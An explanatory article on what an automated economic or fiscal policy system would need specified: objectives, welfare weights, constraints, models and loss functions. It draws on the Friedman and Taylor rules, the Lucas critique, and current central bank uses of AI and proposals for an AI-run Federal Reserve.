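# Specifying objectives for automated economic and fiscal policy

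## What automating economic policy would mean

Economic policy is the use of public powers over money, taxes and spending to steer an economy. In most countries, a central bank sets a short-term interest rate, which affects what households and firms pay to borrow. A finance ministry proposes taxes and how to divide the budget, subject to a legislature's approval. Economists have built mathematical models to help with this work since the 1930s. Automating economic policy means giving part of the work to a computer system, whether a small task such as predicting next quarter's inflation or the choice of the interest rate itself.

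Policymakers can work toward a vague goal for years because they decide what it means one case at a time. For example, Nabiullina (2026), in *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*, described the goal that her bank shares with the government as sustainable growth and a stable economy, and through these an environment that improves people's well-being. An automated system that searches for the best policy, however, needs its goal defined before it starts.

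Suppose a finance ministry buys an automated policy system and tells it to maximise national well-being. An objective is the quantity the system has to maximise or minimise, and the ministry has named one without saying how to measure it. An instrument is something the policymaker sets directly, such as tax rates and budget lines for a finance ministry or, for a central bank, mainly an interest rate. A target is an outcome the policymaker wants to reach but can only influence, such as 2% inflation. A constraint is a limit that every permitted policy must respect, even if breaking it would produce a better result.

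The same concern can fall under more than one of these headings, with different results. If the ministry makes a debt ceiling a constraint, the system discards every budget that breaches it. If low debt is a target, a breach only lowers a budget's score, and a large enough gain elsewhere can offset it. An official who says "keep debt low" still has to decide whether that is a constraint or a target.

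### What the instruction leaves out

Before the system can act, somebody has to decide whose well-being counts, how to measure it, how to add it up across people, what period to consider, which constraints apply, which model of the economy to use, and who may revise these choices. Any one of them can change the resulting policy.

Suppose a ministry has €1 billion left to spend. It can cut taxes for a million middle-income workers, who would gain €1,000 each, or open clinics that give 100,000 poor residents treatment worth €8,000 each. If an automated system adds up the benefits in euros, the tax cut scores higher, at €1 billion to €800 million. If the system counts each euro of benefit to a poor person twice as much as a euro to a middle earner, the clinics score higher, at €1.6 billion. Economists call this multiplier a welfare weight, and economic data alone cannot determine its right value.

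If half of the clinics' patients are foreign nationals, all the workers are citizens, and "national" means citizens only, the clinics' score falls back to €800 million and the tax cut again scores higher. The choice of measure can also put the tax cut ahead, but less visibly. Well-being cannot be measured directly, so the ministry needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. If it picks household disposable income, the clinics score zero, because free treatment is not counted as income.

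The rate at which a ministry discounts future benefits matters most for projects that pay off late. A flood barrier might cost €1 billion today and prevent €3 billion of damage in 40 years. That benefit is worth about €2 billion today at a discount rate of 1% a year and about €0.6 billion at 4%, so it exceeds the cost only at the lower rate.

Constraints are easy to forget because officials know many of them without writing them down. No civil servant would propose to stop paying one region's pensions in order to build another region's roads, so a ministry may never have listed that option as forbidden. An automated search over budgets would include it unless someone had explicitly ruled it out.

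An automated system also needs a model, a set of assumptions about what each instrument does. At the July press conference, a journalist told Nabiullina that some members of parliament believe a cut in the key rate, the Bank of Russia's main interest rate, translates directly into economic growth. She replied that a study by her bank had found that a sharp cut under current conditions would bring hyperinflation and lower growth. Two systems with the same objective could therefore move the rate in opposite directions if one were built on the parliamentarians' assumption and the other on the bank's finding.

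When business representatives suggested raising Russia's 4% inflation target, central bank governor Elvira Nabiullina refused, partly because changing a target after missing it would undermine confidence in the policy. The same concern applies to an automated system's objective. Someone needs the power to revise the objective as laws and public opinion change, but if the people who run the system can revise it whenever the results look bad, it no longer constrains them.

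### Tinbergen's rule and the need for weights

Much of this vocabulary comes from Jan Tinbergen, the Dutch economist who shared the first Nobel Prize in economics and became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945. *The Old Theory of Economic Policy and the New Institutionalism* likens his approach to systems analysis in engineering, in that he represented the economy as a structural model and sorted some of its variables into instruments and targets. He took the values of the targets as given and solved for the instruments, whereas an ordinary forecaster takes policy as known and works out the results.

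Tinbergen's rule, as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics words it, is that a government with several targets needs at least as many instruments. The rule follows from counting equations and unknowns, since each target adds an equation that the solution must satisfy and each instrument adds an unknown with which to satisfy it. *Targets and Instruments* (Tinbergen, 2018), a dictionary entry reprinted after his death, treats matching the two numbers as necessary but not sufficient.

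A small invented model shows the rule at work. Let R be a rise in the interest rate in percentage points and G a rise in public spending as a percentage of national income, and let the model say:

change in inflation = −0.5 × R + 0.25 × G

change in unemployment = 0.5 × R − 0.5 × G

The government wants inflation half a point lower and unemployment unchanged. In the second equation, G must equal R, and substituting that into the first gives a value of 2 for both. Raising the rate by two points and increasing spending by 2% of national income therefore hits both targets exactly, without anyone having to say which matters more.

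The instruments must also be independent, meaning they must affect the targets in different proportions. If the 0.25 in the first equation were 0.5, raising spending would affect inflation and unemployment in the same proportions as cutting the interest rate, so the government would in effect have only one instrument. Interest rates and public spending may come close to this in practice, since both affect prices and jobs mainly by raising or lowering total demand. The mix of the two has more effect on how output is divided between investment and consumption than on prices and jobs.

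Different institutions also often control fiscal and monetary policy. According to Nabiullina, Russian fiscal policy was expansionary and monetary policy tight in July 2026. She presented the combination as coordinated, reasoning that the more money reaches the economy through the budget, the less should reach it through private credit. A system that belongs to the finance ministry alone would have to treat the interest rate as someone else's decision.

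When there are too few instruments to hit every target, the objective must state how large a miss on one target is worth accepting to reduce a miss on another. Suppose that only the interest rate is available, inflation is one point above target and unemployment is where the government wants it. A loss function, which is an objective to minimise, could add the square of the inflation miss to the square of the unemployment miss multiplied by a weight w. The best rate rise then depends on w, even though the economic model above stays the same. With w at 1, it is one point, which leaves both variables half a point off target. With w at 3, it is half a point. With w at 0, it is two points, which brings inflation to target but leaves unemployment one point too high.

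A finance ministry needs weights even though it has thousands of budget lines to use as instruments, because the budget ties those lines together. With taxes and borrowing fixed, an extra euro for clinics is a euro less for schools or police. Central banks have fewer instruments, and their choice of w is debated in public. For example, Isabel Schnabel (2026), of the European Central Bank (ECB), describes arguments, often based on a comparison with the United States, that the ECB should place greater weight on employment alongside price stability.

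### Four degrees of automation

How much of the objective people have to specify depends on what the system does. A forecasting aid predicts an outcome, such as inflation in six months, and leaves the decision to people, so its builders need a measure of accuracy but not a theory of well-being.

An automated adviser recommends settings for policy instruments, or ranks several options, and people remain free to reject its advice. Ranking requires an objective, whether or not anyone has stated one. If an official asks a chatbot which of three budgets is best, the answer reflects some weighting of goals that the official may not know.

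A fixed formula, or policy rule, calculates a policy setting directly from data. Many countries already use one to raise public pensions each year in line with prices. Legislators make the value judgements when they choose the formula, and the computer applies it without searching for the best setting.

An optimiser with authority to act searches for the policy settings that score best on its objective and puts them into effect without approval. No official can catch a badly chosen weight in the objective before it affects the tax rate, so the only safeguard is to write the objective well. A 2026 proposal for an AI-run Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, shows interest in giving machines more than an advisory role.

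A system's authority on this scale does not rise with its sophistication. The pension formula is one line of arithmetic and determines billions in spending, while a far more capable language model that drafts briefing notes has no effect on spending until somebody acts on them.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a forum owned by central banks, makes a coarser distinction. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), its report to the G20 group of large economies, separates "AI copilots", which assist staff, from autonomous "AI agents", which could take over narrowly defined tasks in the medium term. As an example of agents, it cites experiments in which simple AI agents managed cash in a payment system, weighing the cost of delay against the cost of holding liquidity. This is a real optimisation task, but its objective is much narrower than that of setting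 a country's interest rate.

### Where central banks and finance ministries stand

The best-documented system close to an interest-rate decision is a forecasting aid at the ECB. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that the bank has used in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. The model, a quantile regression forest, draws on 60 variables, including inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. A single decision tree sorts past periods into groups, for instance by whether wages were growing quickly and then by whether firms expected to raise prices, and records the inflation that followed in each group. A forest combines many such trees, each built from a different part of the data. "Quantile" means that the model keeps the spread of outcomes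 as well as their average, so economists can see how likely inflation is to overshoot the official projection.

In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, lay mostly or entirely above the official projection. Inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above that projection. When the projection was near the middle of the range, it was more accurate. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four quarters, and two of the four economists who report them also helped write the research paper behind the model. Arce and colleagues say that the ECB has already used the model to help produce its short-term inflation forecast, so the two forecasts are not independent. However accurate the model is, it does not show how much the ECB should mind an overshoot of 0.2 points.

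Other central banks use AI in similar or more modest ways. In *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, Cingari (2026) reports that Germany's Bundesbank has text-based assistants and a model called MILA that evaluates the communications of euro-area central banks, and finds that the Federal Reserve is debating AI's economic effects more than it is using AI. At the Bank of Canada, staff use machine learning to estimate current economic activity from payments data, and a software bot files settlement records. In *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) expect agents to take over the routine checking of incoming data while people handle the ambiguous cases.

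The BIS encourages all this but does not support letting AI make the decision itself. In Reuters' *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (June 2024), senior BIS official Cecilia Skingsley said she could not see a future in which AI sets interest rates. Part of the case was technical. The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) judged that AI could not yet perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgement, and pointed to language models that solved a well-known puzzle but failed when someone changed its names and dates. This argument rests on the models of mid-2024 and weakens as models improve. Skingsley's other reason, "We like to hold humans accountable", does not depend on how capable the AI is.

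The 2025 report adds that the more accurate machine-learning models are hard to explain. They combine so many variables in such complex ways that economists struggle to tell which ones drive a forecast, and a central bank that cannot say why it expects inflation to rise will have trouble defending a rate increase. The BIS also cites a survey in which American households trusted generative AI less than human-operated services, particularly in areas such as banking and public policy.

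According to the Bank of Russia's transcript of a February 2026 press conference, Nabiullina objected that AI draws its conclusions from historical data, so a bank that followed it in a fast-changing economy "might get trapped by the past". This is a weaker argument against AI in particular than it sounds, because economists' conventional models also learn from old data, and she herself extended the point to models generally. The ECB's experience points the other way, since Arce and colleagues found their model most useful in the volatile years after the pandemic, when traditional models struggled with conflicting signals. Nabiullina's second reason, that a rate decision benefits from people arguing out different opinions, is stronger. In July her own board weighed a hold against a quarter-point cut, and a few members favoured an increase.

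The Bank of Russia's limits on using AI in monetary policy are a little unclear. In February Nabiullina said that AI tools give a fuller view of the economy when the bank discusses monetary policy, and that staff use such models in analysis and then debate the results. In April, Realnoe Vremya's *Набиуллина* quoted her as saying that the bank did not use AI in discussing or deciding monetary policy. The two statements are consistent if AI may shape the material that the board reads but may not recommend a rate. By July Gazeta.ru was also reporting more modest uses, such as handling complaints and rewriting the bank's texts in plainer language.

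Less public information is available about how finance ministries and budget offices use AI. One example is a Russian government system for monitoring national projects and state programmes, described by Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko. Vedomosti's *Набиуллина рассказала про использование ИИ в работе Банка России* (2026) reports that the system uses AI to forecast which programmes will miss their goals and takes no final decisions. It can predict that a road programme will finish late, but the officials who wrote the programme's goals had already judged that the road was worth more than a clinic.

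## Fixed rules and the case for an algorithmic central bank

A fixed formula can automate policy without anyone stating an objective. But whoever picked the numbers in the formula still decided, perhaps without noticing, how much inflation matters compared with unemployment, and other people can partly work out what they decided.

### Friedman's money-growth rule

The economist Milton Friedman wanted the central bank to increase the quantity of money by the same percentage every year, in booms and recessions alike. Mankiw's *Mac or PC?* (2007) quotes one of his last interviews, in which he said he would still like a computer to run monetary policy. He had in mind growth of 3% to 5% a year in M2, a measure of money that covers cash and most ordinary bank deposits. He added that "it depends very much on how the computer is programmed".

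The reasoning starts from an identity:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + growth of real output

Velocity is the average number of times a dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services in a year. If velocity is steady and output grows by 3% a year, money growth of 4% gives inflation of 1%. The central bank does not need to forecast anything, including whether a recession is coming.

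The formula has no term for unemployment. Friedman cared about unemployment, but he believed that trying to steer it from month to month made it worse. In *An Interview with Milton Friedman* (Taylor, 2001), Stanford economist John Taylor asked him whether he had expected constant money growth to work well in the short run, and Friedman said he didn't think so. The 3% to 5% growth rate is therefore meant to keep prices roughly stable over many years, whatever happens to jobs in any one of them.

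The rule also does not adjust for changes in velocity. If velocity rises by 3% in a year, the same 4% money growth brings 4% inflation, and if it falls by 3%, prices drop by 2%. Friedman told Taylor in 2000 that the relation between money and national income had broken down in the early 1990s. Around the same time, the American economy became much steadier under a committee that followed no such rule. It looked to Friedman as if the Fed had installed a better thermostat, and he was "baffled" because he could not see what officials had learned. Anyone who accepted his case for the rule would not have expected this change, though he allowed that it might be a statistical artefact.

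### The Taylor rule

In 1993 Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate itself:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap. The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The first 2 is an estimate of the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that keeps the economy in balance. The second 2 is the inflation target.

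Suppose inflation is 4% and the output gap is −1%. The formula gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5, or 6.5%. If the coefficient on the gap were 1 instead of 0.5, it would give 6.0%. The half-point difference comes entirely from how strongly the formula responds to lost output. The difference is larger in a deep recession. With inflation at 1% and a gap of −6%, the two versions give −0.5% and −3.5%. Neither version specifies what to do when a central bank cannot cut its rate that far below zero.

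Inflation enters the formula twice, so an extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. The increase has to exceed one point. Otherwise the real interest rate would fall when inflation rose, which would encourage borrowing and push inflation higher.

Taylor set both coefficients to one half because these round numbers matched the Fed's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992 fairly well. He did not derive them from an objective, but we can infer one using the small model from the previous section. In that model, with inflation a point too high and only the interest rate available, the best rise was half a point when w, the weight on unemployment, was 3. A rule that adds half a point to the rate for each point of excess inflation therefore suits somebody with w = 3.

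This inference depends on a model of the economy as well as the formula. If a one-point rise lowered inflation by only a quarter of a point, the same half-point response would imply w = 1.75. A coefficient reflects both the goals and the economic beliefs of whoever chose it, and a reader cannot separate the two from the coefficient alone. Legislators could vote unanimously for the Taylor rule while disagreeing about the goals of policy and how the economy works.

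The rate a formula gives also depends heavily on its inputs, as recent American figures show. According to The Straits Times' *US Fed has ‘work to do’ to lower inflation, Williams says* (2026), the Fed's rate stood at 3.75% to 4% in late November 2026, and John Williams, president of the New York Fed, expected inflation of 3.5% at the end of the year. With no output gap, the Taylor rule then gives 6.25%. It would give the actual rate only if output were almost 5% below capacity, which is unlikely with unemployment at 4.1%. But Williams also expected inflation to fall to just above 2% in 2027, and using that figure gives a little over 4%, close to the actual rate. (His forecast presumably assumes some further rate rises.) Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, was less patient in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Banks in a Bind*, a podcast episode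 of October 2026. He thought the Fed was well behind on inflation and did not need much more information.

The output gap is harder still, because nobody can observe it. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) argues that AI may make it almost impossible to tell in real time whether the economy is overheating or its capacity is changing. The formula also leaves out bank failures, asset prices and the exchange rate. No major central bank has bound itself to the formula, so a bank can set it aside in an emergency without following any procedure.

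### Automatic rules in public finance

Friedman told Taylor that he had first favoured tax and spending rules that balanced the budget on average but produced deficits in recessions, which would speed up money growth, and surpluses in booms, which would slow it down. He gave this up when his statistical work persuaded him that constant money growth was simpler. Governments have still kept versions of the fiscal rules.

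The most common fixed rules are automatic stabilisers, taxes and benefits that respond to the economy without a new decision. Suppose a worker who earns €3,000 a month and pays €800 in tax loses her job and receives €1,500 in benefits. Her disposable income falls by €700, and the government's budget absorbs the other €2,300. This split results from tax rates and benefit levels that legislators chose for reasons other than managing recessions. A self-employed person who never qualified for benefits gets much less help. In an emergency, legislators usually add to stabilisers rather than suspend them, as the US Congress did in 2020 when it gave unemployed people an extra $600 a week.

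A benefit trigger starts new spending when an indicator crosses a threshold. In 2019, the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a point above its lowest level of the previous twelve months. If the low was 3.6%, payments would start when the average reached 4.1%. Choosing half a point is a value judgement, since a lower threshold would bring help sooner but raise more false alarms. The indicator crossed the threshold in July 2024 and no recession followed, so an automatic scheme would have sent out money while the Fed was still trying to bring inflation down.

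The Sahm rule measures the rise in unemployment, not its level. If unemployment climbed to 9% and stayed there for over a year, the indicator would fall back to zero. The same problem arose in the United States after 2008, in an existing programme that gives extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high compared with the previous two years. When unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, the extra weeks were about to end, so Congress had to let states use the previous three years for the comparison instead.

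Switzerland's debt brake, which voters approved in 2001, limits borrowing by capping federal spending at revenue multiplied by the ratio of trend output to actual output. If revenue is 80 billion francs and trend output is 2% above actual output, the government may spend 81.6 billion and run a deficit of 1.6 billion. In a boom the ratio drops below 1 and the formula requires a surplus. Over a full cycle the debt stays roughly constant in francs and shrinks relative to a growing economy. The formula therefore sets an objective for public debt, although it contains no debt figure. The cap also counts a franc spent on a railway tunnel the same as a franc spent on salaries, whatever each is worth to later generations.

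The Swiss parliament can raise the cap for exceptional events by a majority of all members in both chambers. The extra borrowing goes into a separate account that later budgets must pay off, normally within six years. After the pandemic, parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Germany suspended its own debt brake from 2020 to 2023 and in 2025 amended its constitution to exempt most defence spending.

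### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s and 1970s many economists thought they could do better than fixed formulas by using optimal control, a set of methods that engineers used to guide rockets. An economist fitted a model of dozens or hundreds of equations to past data, wrote down a loss function, and had a computer find the path of interest rates, taxes and spending with the lowest expected loss. The British government appointed a Committee on Policy Optimisation to examine the idea, and it reported in 1978.

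Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago published the most damaging objection in 1976. The equations in such a model describe how people behaved under past policies. But people, unlike rockets, act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their behaviour and therefore the equations used to choose that policy.

Suppose that inflation has been near 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. A statistician who has no data on expectations will find this pattern:

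unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

An optimiser told to bring unemployment down to 3% will choose inflation of 6%. This works at first, but then workers ask for wages to match 6% inflation, firms plan for it, and unemployment returns to 5%. If the system then raises expected inflation in its equation from 2% to 6% and tries again, it will choose 10%. Friedman had made the same argument in 1968, and guessed that the early gains would last two to five years. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which made his argument hard to dismiss.

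Economists responded by building expectations into their models, and they kept using optimal control in a more limited role. In speeches in 2012, Janet Yellen, later chair of the Fed, cited optimal control calculations as one input among several. Time inconsistency was another theoretical problem for optimal control. It is the finding that a policymaker who chooses the best policy afresh each year has a reason to break earlier promises.

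Friedman's distrust of optimisers went back to the Second World War, when he worked as a statistician on alloys for jet engines. As he told Taylor, he fitted an equation with about half a dozen variables to experimental data on how long turbine blades lasted under load. It fitted very well, and he used it to design a new alloy, keeping each variable within the range the experiments had covered. The equation predicted that the blade would last about 200 hours, but when engineers at MIT made the alloy, it broke in an hour or two. The search for the best result had led to a combination of ingredients unlike any in the data, where the equation was wrong. Lucas's objection does not explain this failure, because it concerns expectations, which metals do not have.

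Data from a period of successful monetary policy can also mislead a system that learns from history, as Friedman's thermostat illustrates. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly moves. Someone who looked only at fuel use and indoor temperature would conclude that the furnace has no effect.

Fixed rules have these problems too. The link between money and income also broke down, and Goodhart's law holds that a link can fail because policymakers start to rely on it. But people can learn a published formula and adapt to it once, while a system that keeps revising its policy gives them something new to adapt to with each revision.

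### Handing over the interest rate

Friedman believed that even well-meaning officials did harm. He estimated that monetary policy takes roughly six to fifteen months to have an effect, so a committee that reacts to today's figures tends to act too late and then too strongly. Nelson (2007), writing in the St. Louis Fed's *Review*, reports that Friedman blamed badly timed fine-tuning for worsening the business cycle even in the 1950s, a decade whose stable prices he admired.

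Officials also face political pressure. Friedman told Taylor that in 1970 or 1971 President Nixon asked him to urge Fed chairman Arthur Burns to increase the money supply faster. Friedman warned that this would only bring more inflation, and Nixon answered that they could worry about that after the election. According to Friedman, Burns had testified that money growth above 6% or 7% a year would cause inflation, and then let it grow faster. This is one man's recollection, but if it is right, better forecasts would not have helped, because Burns already knew what would happen. The failure was one of incentives, and a fixed formula would not have responded to electoral pressure.

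A president can still pressure whoever can change the formula. Friedman recognized this, and told the Academy of Achievement that the essential problem was how to get the rule into law and give board members a personal interest in following it. In *Monetary Policy Structures* he looked for an arrangement under which officials who cared only about their private interests would still serve the public.

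Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a biography of former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and a history of the AI company DeepMind, argued in the New York Times on 26 November 2026 that advances in AI mean the time for an algorithmic Fed has come. His essay, "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots.", names the proposed system "Milton". Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*, welcomed the essay and its praise for Friedman's ideas. Fitzgerald is not a neutral judge, because he has called for a machine-run Fed for nearly two decades.

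Friedman's computer needed no advances in AI, since a clerk could work out 4% growth in the money supply by hand. AI matters only if the machine is meant to assess the state of the economy and adjust to it, which is what Friedman wanted to stop people from doing. He told Taylor that nobody could understand the economy well enough to predict small changes, and that he doubted anyone really understood a model with 40 equations. Anyone who wants an AI to set the interest rate has to argue that these limits on understanding no longer apply.

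Mint's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* points out that inflation figures arrive weeks late and that statisticians revise employment figures months afterwards, so central banks sometimes wait too long. An AI could draw on faster data, and the European Central Bank's machine-learning model has already given useful warnings about inflation. Engineers could also test Milton on thousands of invented crises before it set a real rate, which nobody can do with a committee. But those crises would come from a model, to which Lucas's objection applies. Forecasting inflation is also easier than knowing how a rate change will affect it, particularly when no past data come from an economy in which everyone knew that an AI was setting the rate.

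### Simple rules against forecasts

The Federal Reserve (2026) named outside experts in July to lead five task forces, on communications, its balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. The productivity and jobs task force is assessing the economic effects of AI, but none of the published remits includes having a machine set interest rates. That task force is led by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that Fed chairman Kevin Warsh expected findings from the task forces by the end of the year.

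Before taking office, Warsh argued that an AI productivity boom would hold down inflation and so justify lower rates. Krugman replied in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates* that nobody yet knew whether the boom would come, and that spending on data centres was raising the prices of electricity and memory chips.

After the task force's conference on 16 November, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, drew a more general lesson. Its *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* says that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by roughly a factor of ten, and that even Andreessen could rule out only the extremes. It adds that earlier in 2026 the Fed had seen no chance of a rate rise and was now about to make its second. It argues that a central bank that cannot predict its own rate should not base that rate on predictions about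 AI, and should instead follow a rule tied to observed conditions such as inflation and unemployment. The rule would then respond to any boom once it appeared in the data. In Cochrane (2025), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution similarly suggested that the Fed should either improve its forecasts dramatically or stop depending on them and state how it will react to events.

A published rule would also address Warsh's complaint, reported by ABA Banking Journal, that investors spend too much effort guessing how the Fed will react to news instead of studying the news. Investors could use the formula to calculate the Fed's reaction.

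Cato's argument is strong against officials who cut rates in anticipation of a boom, but weaker as a claim that a simple rule would handle the boom by itself. Suppose AI raises the economy's capacity by 3% and statisticians do not notice for two years. If output also grows by 3%, it will look like overheating, and the Taylor rule will return a rate 1.5 points too high. Faster growth might also raise the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, which would make the first 2 in the formula too low. Somebody has to revise these numbers, which takes a judgement about the future of AI. The delays that Friedman worried about also matter, because a rule that responds only once inflation appears in the data can act a year or more too late.

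Cato's argument predates Mallaby's essay and was aimed at human forecasters. It works against Milton only to the extent that Milton would set rates by long-range forecasts. An AI could instead run a simple rule and help estimate the output gap, which would be a much smaller change than the name suggests.

### Events that no rule foresaw

Walter Heller, President Kennedy's former chief economic adviser, put the main objection to Friedman in a debate published in 1969. *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*, by Hetzel, quotes him as saying "[L]et's not lock the steering gear into place" when everyone knows that the road ahead has turns. Friedman partly conceded the point in the interview that Mankiw reproduced. He said that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better than a fixed rate of money growth, but only rarely, and that the computer would at least have prevented the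 disasters.

March 2020 was one of the rare occasions when there was good reason to depart from a rule. The latest American data showed inflation a little under 2% and output close to capacity, which implied an interest rate of nearly 4% under the Taylor rule. The Fed instead cut its rate by 1.5 percentage points to almost zero, in two emergency steps, because officials had read the news about the virus. A rule tied to observed data would have responded weeks or months later. An AI that could read the news might have moved as fast as the officials, which is an advantage over a formula, but it would have been using discretion.

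The usual remedy for gaps in a fixed rule is an escape clause. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank of England to back its notes with gold beyond a fixed amount. The Act had no escape clause, so ministers improvised one during the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866 by promising to protect the Bank if it broke the limit. In two of the three cases, the promise alone calmed the markets. A clause written in advance could have specified who could invoke it, but it could hardly have specified when, because a list of qualifying emergencies has the same gaps as the rule.

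Some central banks fix the target and leave the instrument to judgement. Libnanews' *Canada : la Banque maintient sa cible d’inflation à 2 %* (2026) reports that the Bank of Canada has renewed its 2% inflation target until the end of 2031. Its governing council may choose not to raise rates in response to a temporary supply shock, because a higher rate slows demand but does not restore missing deliveries. It may act sooner if the price rises start to spread. To give Milton the same freedom, somebody would have to specify how much extra inflation to tolerate, and for how long, in order to protect jobs.

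The Fed has not written down, even for its human members, which of its two goals takes priority when they conflict. Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, argues that the Fed has in practice put price stability first and should say so in writing.

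## The objective of an interest-rate setter

An optimiser that sets the interest rate needs a number for how much output matters compared with inflation. Economists usually supply that number in a loss function like this one:

loss = (π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)² + μ(i − i₋₁)²

Here π is inflation, y is the output gap and i is the interest rate. The starred letters are the values the policymaker wants, i₋₁ is the interest rate in the previous period, and λ and μ are weights. The optimiser adds up the loss over future quarters and searches for the interest rates that minimise the total.

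Central banks already calculate such paths as advice. The Bundesbank (2023) describes "optimal policy projections", which start from the policy that financial markets expect and work out how far the central bank should depart from it to fulfil its mandate. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) shows the calculation for a textbook model and then for more elaborate ones, including one in which households differ.

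### The choices in the formula

Measured inflation depends on which prices are counted. The Fed's 2% target refers to the price index for personal consumption expenditures. News reports more often use the consumer price index, which has tended to rise a few tenths of a percentage point faster per year. The ECB's index leaves out most of the cost of owning a home. An automated rate-setter with the right target but the wrong index would keep policy slightly too tight or too loose for years without any single decision looking odd.

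Most central banks in rich countries target 2% inflation rather than zero, partly because interest rates tend to be higher when inflation is higher, which leaves more room to cut them in a recession. The usual target for the output gap is zero.

The horizon matters because rate changes take time to affect inflation. An optimiser that counted only the next two quarters would need very large rate changes to influence inflation in that time. Researchers usually set a long horizon and weight each quarter at 99% of the one before, so missing the target ten years from now counts about two-thirds as much as missing it today. The ECB aims for 2% inflation "over the medium term" and does not define that in years.

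Squaring the misses is also a choice. With a 2% target, it makes inflation of 1% as bad as inflation of 3%, and it makes one year that misses by two points worse than two years that each miss by one. Real mandates have not always been symmetric. Until 2021 the ECB aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%", which suggested that it considered overshooting worse than undershooting. Before 2020 the Fed spoke of responding to deviations of employment from its maximum level in either direction. It changed this to shortfalls in 2020, then dropped the new wording in 2025.

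The last term penalises rate changes. Households do not care about these for their own sake, but abrupt moves can unsettle banks and bond markets, and a central bank with uncertain data may prefer small steps. Because the term is squared, the penalty for a single cut of 1.5 points is six times the total penalty for six cuts of a quarter point. A large μ in a machine's objective would therefore have favoured spreading out the Fed's cuts of March 2020.

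The remaining parameter is λ, the weight on output. American law requires the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but doesn't specify weights. The Fed's staff needed weights for their own calculations. According to Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, staff briefing papers have used equal weights on inflation, unemployment and rate changes, as well as other combinations. Harker's proposal that the Fed state in writing that price stability comes first would not determine λ, unless "first" means that λ is zero.

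### A supply shock

The value of λ makes no difference as long as the central bank can reach both targets at once. If weak demand lowers both output and inflation, a lower interest rate helps with both. A jump in oil prices is harder to respond to, because it raises inflation without raising output.

Let the shock add two points to inflation, and let each 1% of lost output take half a point off:

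inflation gap = 0.5y + 2

The inflation gap is inflation minus its target. With y* at zero and no penalty on rate changes, the optimiser minimises (0.5y + 2)² + λy². Setting the derivative to zero gives an output gap of y = −1 / (0.25 + λ). With λ at 1, the best output gap is −0.8% and inflation stays 1.6 points above target. With λ at 0.25, the best output gap is −2% and inflation stays 1 point above target.

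A λ of 0.25 and a λ of 1 can both be described as "equal weights". *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021) uses a common rule of thumb that two points of output gap correspond to one point of unemployment, so the squared unemployment gap is a quarter of the squared output gap. Someone who minds a point of unemployment as much as a point of inflation therefore has a λ of 0.25, while someone who minds a point of output as much as a point of inflation has a λ of 1. An instruction to "treat the two goals equally" doesn't specify which λ to use.

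By the same rule of thumb, moving from the first policy to the second raises unemployment by 0.6 points, or about a million American jobs, and lowers inflation by 0.6 points. Most of the harm from the second policy falls on the million people who lose their jobs, who tend to be young or badly paid. The harm from the first is spread more widely. Someone with $20,000 in an account that pays no interest loses $120 of purchasing power from the extra inflation, and a worker whose pay rises more slowly than prices loses too. A homeowner who owes $300,000 at a fixed rate gains about $1,800 if her income keeps up with prices. The loss function contains only national averages, so it leaves out these differences, but whoever picks λ is still choosing between these groups.

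### Woodford's derivation

In *Interest and Prices* (2003), Michael Woodford, an economist at Columbia University, showed how to derive λ from households' preferences. He starts with a model in which each firm can change its price only at random intervals. When there is inflation, firms that have just changed their prices charge more than firms that have not, even if their goods cost the same to make. Households then buy too much from the cheaper firms and too little from the others, which wastes labour.

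Woodford writes down the household's utility from consumption and leisure and approximates it for small fluctuations. The result is a loss function with squared inflation and the squared output gap, and the weight comes out as

λ = κ / θ

where κ is the rise in inflation when output goes up by 1%, and θ measures how readily customers switch between products when their prices differ. A high θ makes λ small, because customers who switch readily turn a given difference in prices into more waste. With Woodford's figures, κ is about 0.024 and θ is about 8, so λ is 0.003. These figures use quarterly inflation. At annual rates inflation is four times as large and its square 16 times as large, which brings λ to about 0.05. A point of inflation then counts as much as about 20 squared points of output gap.

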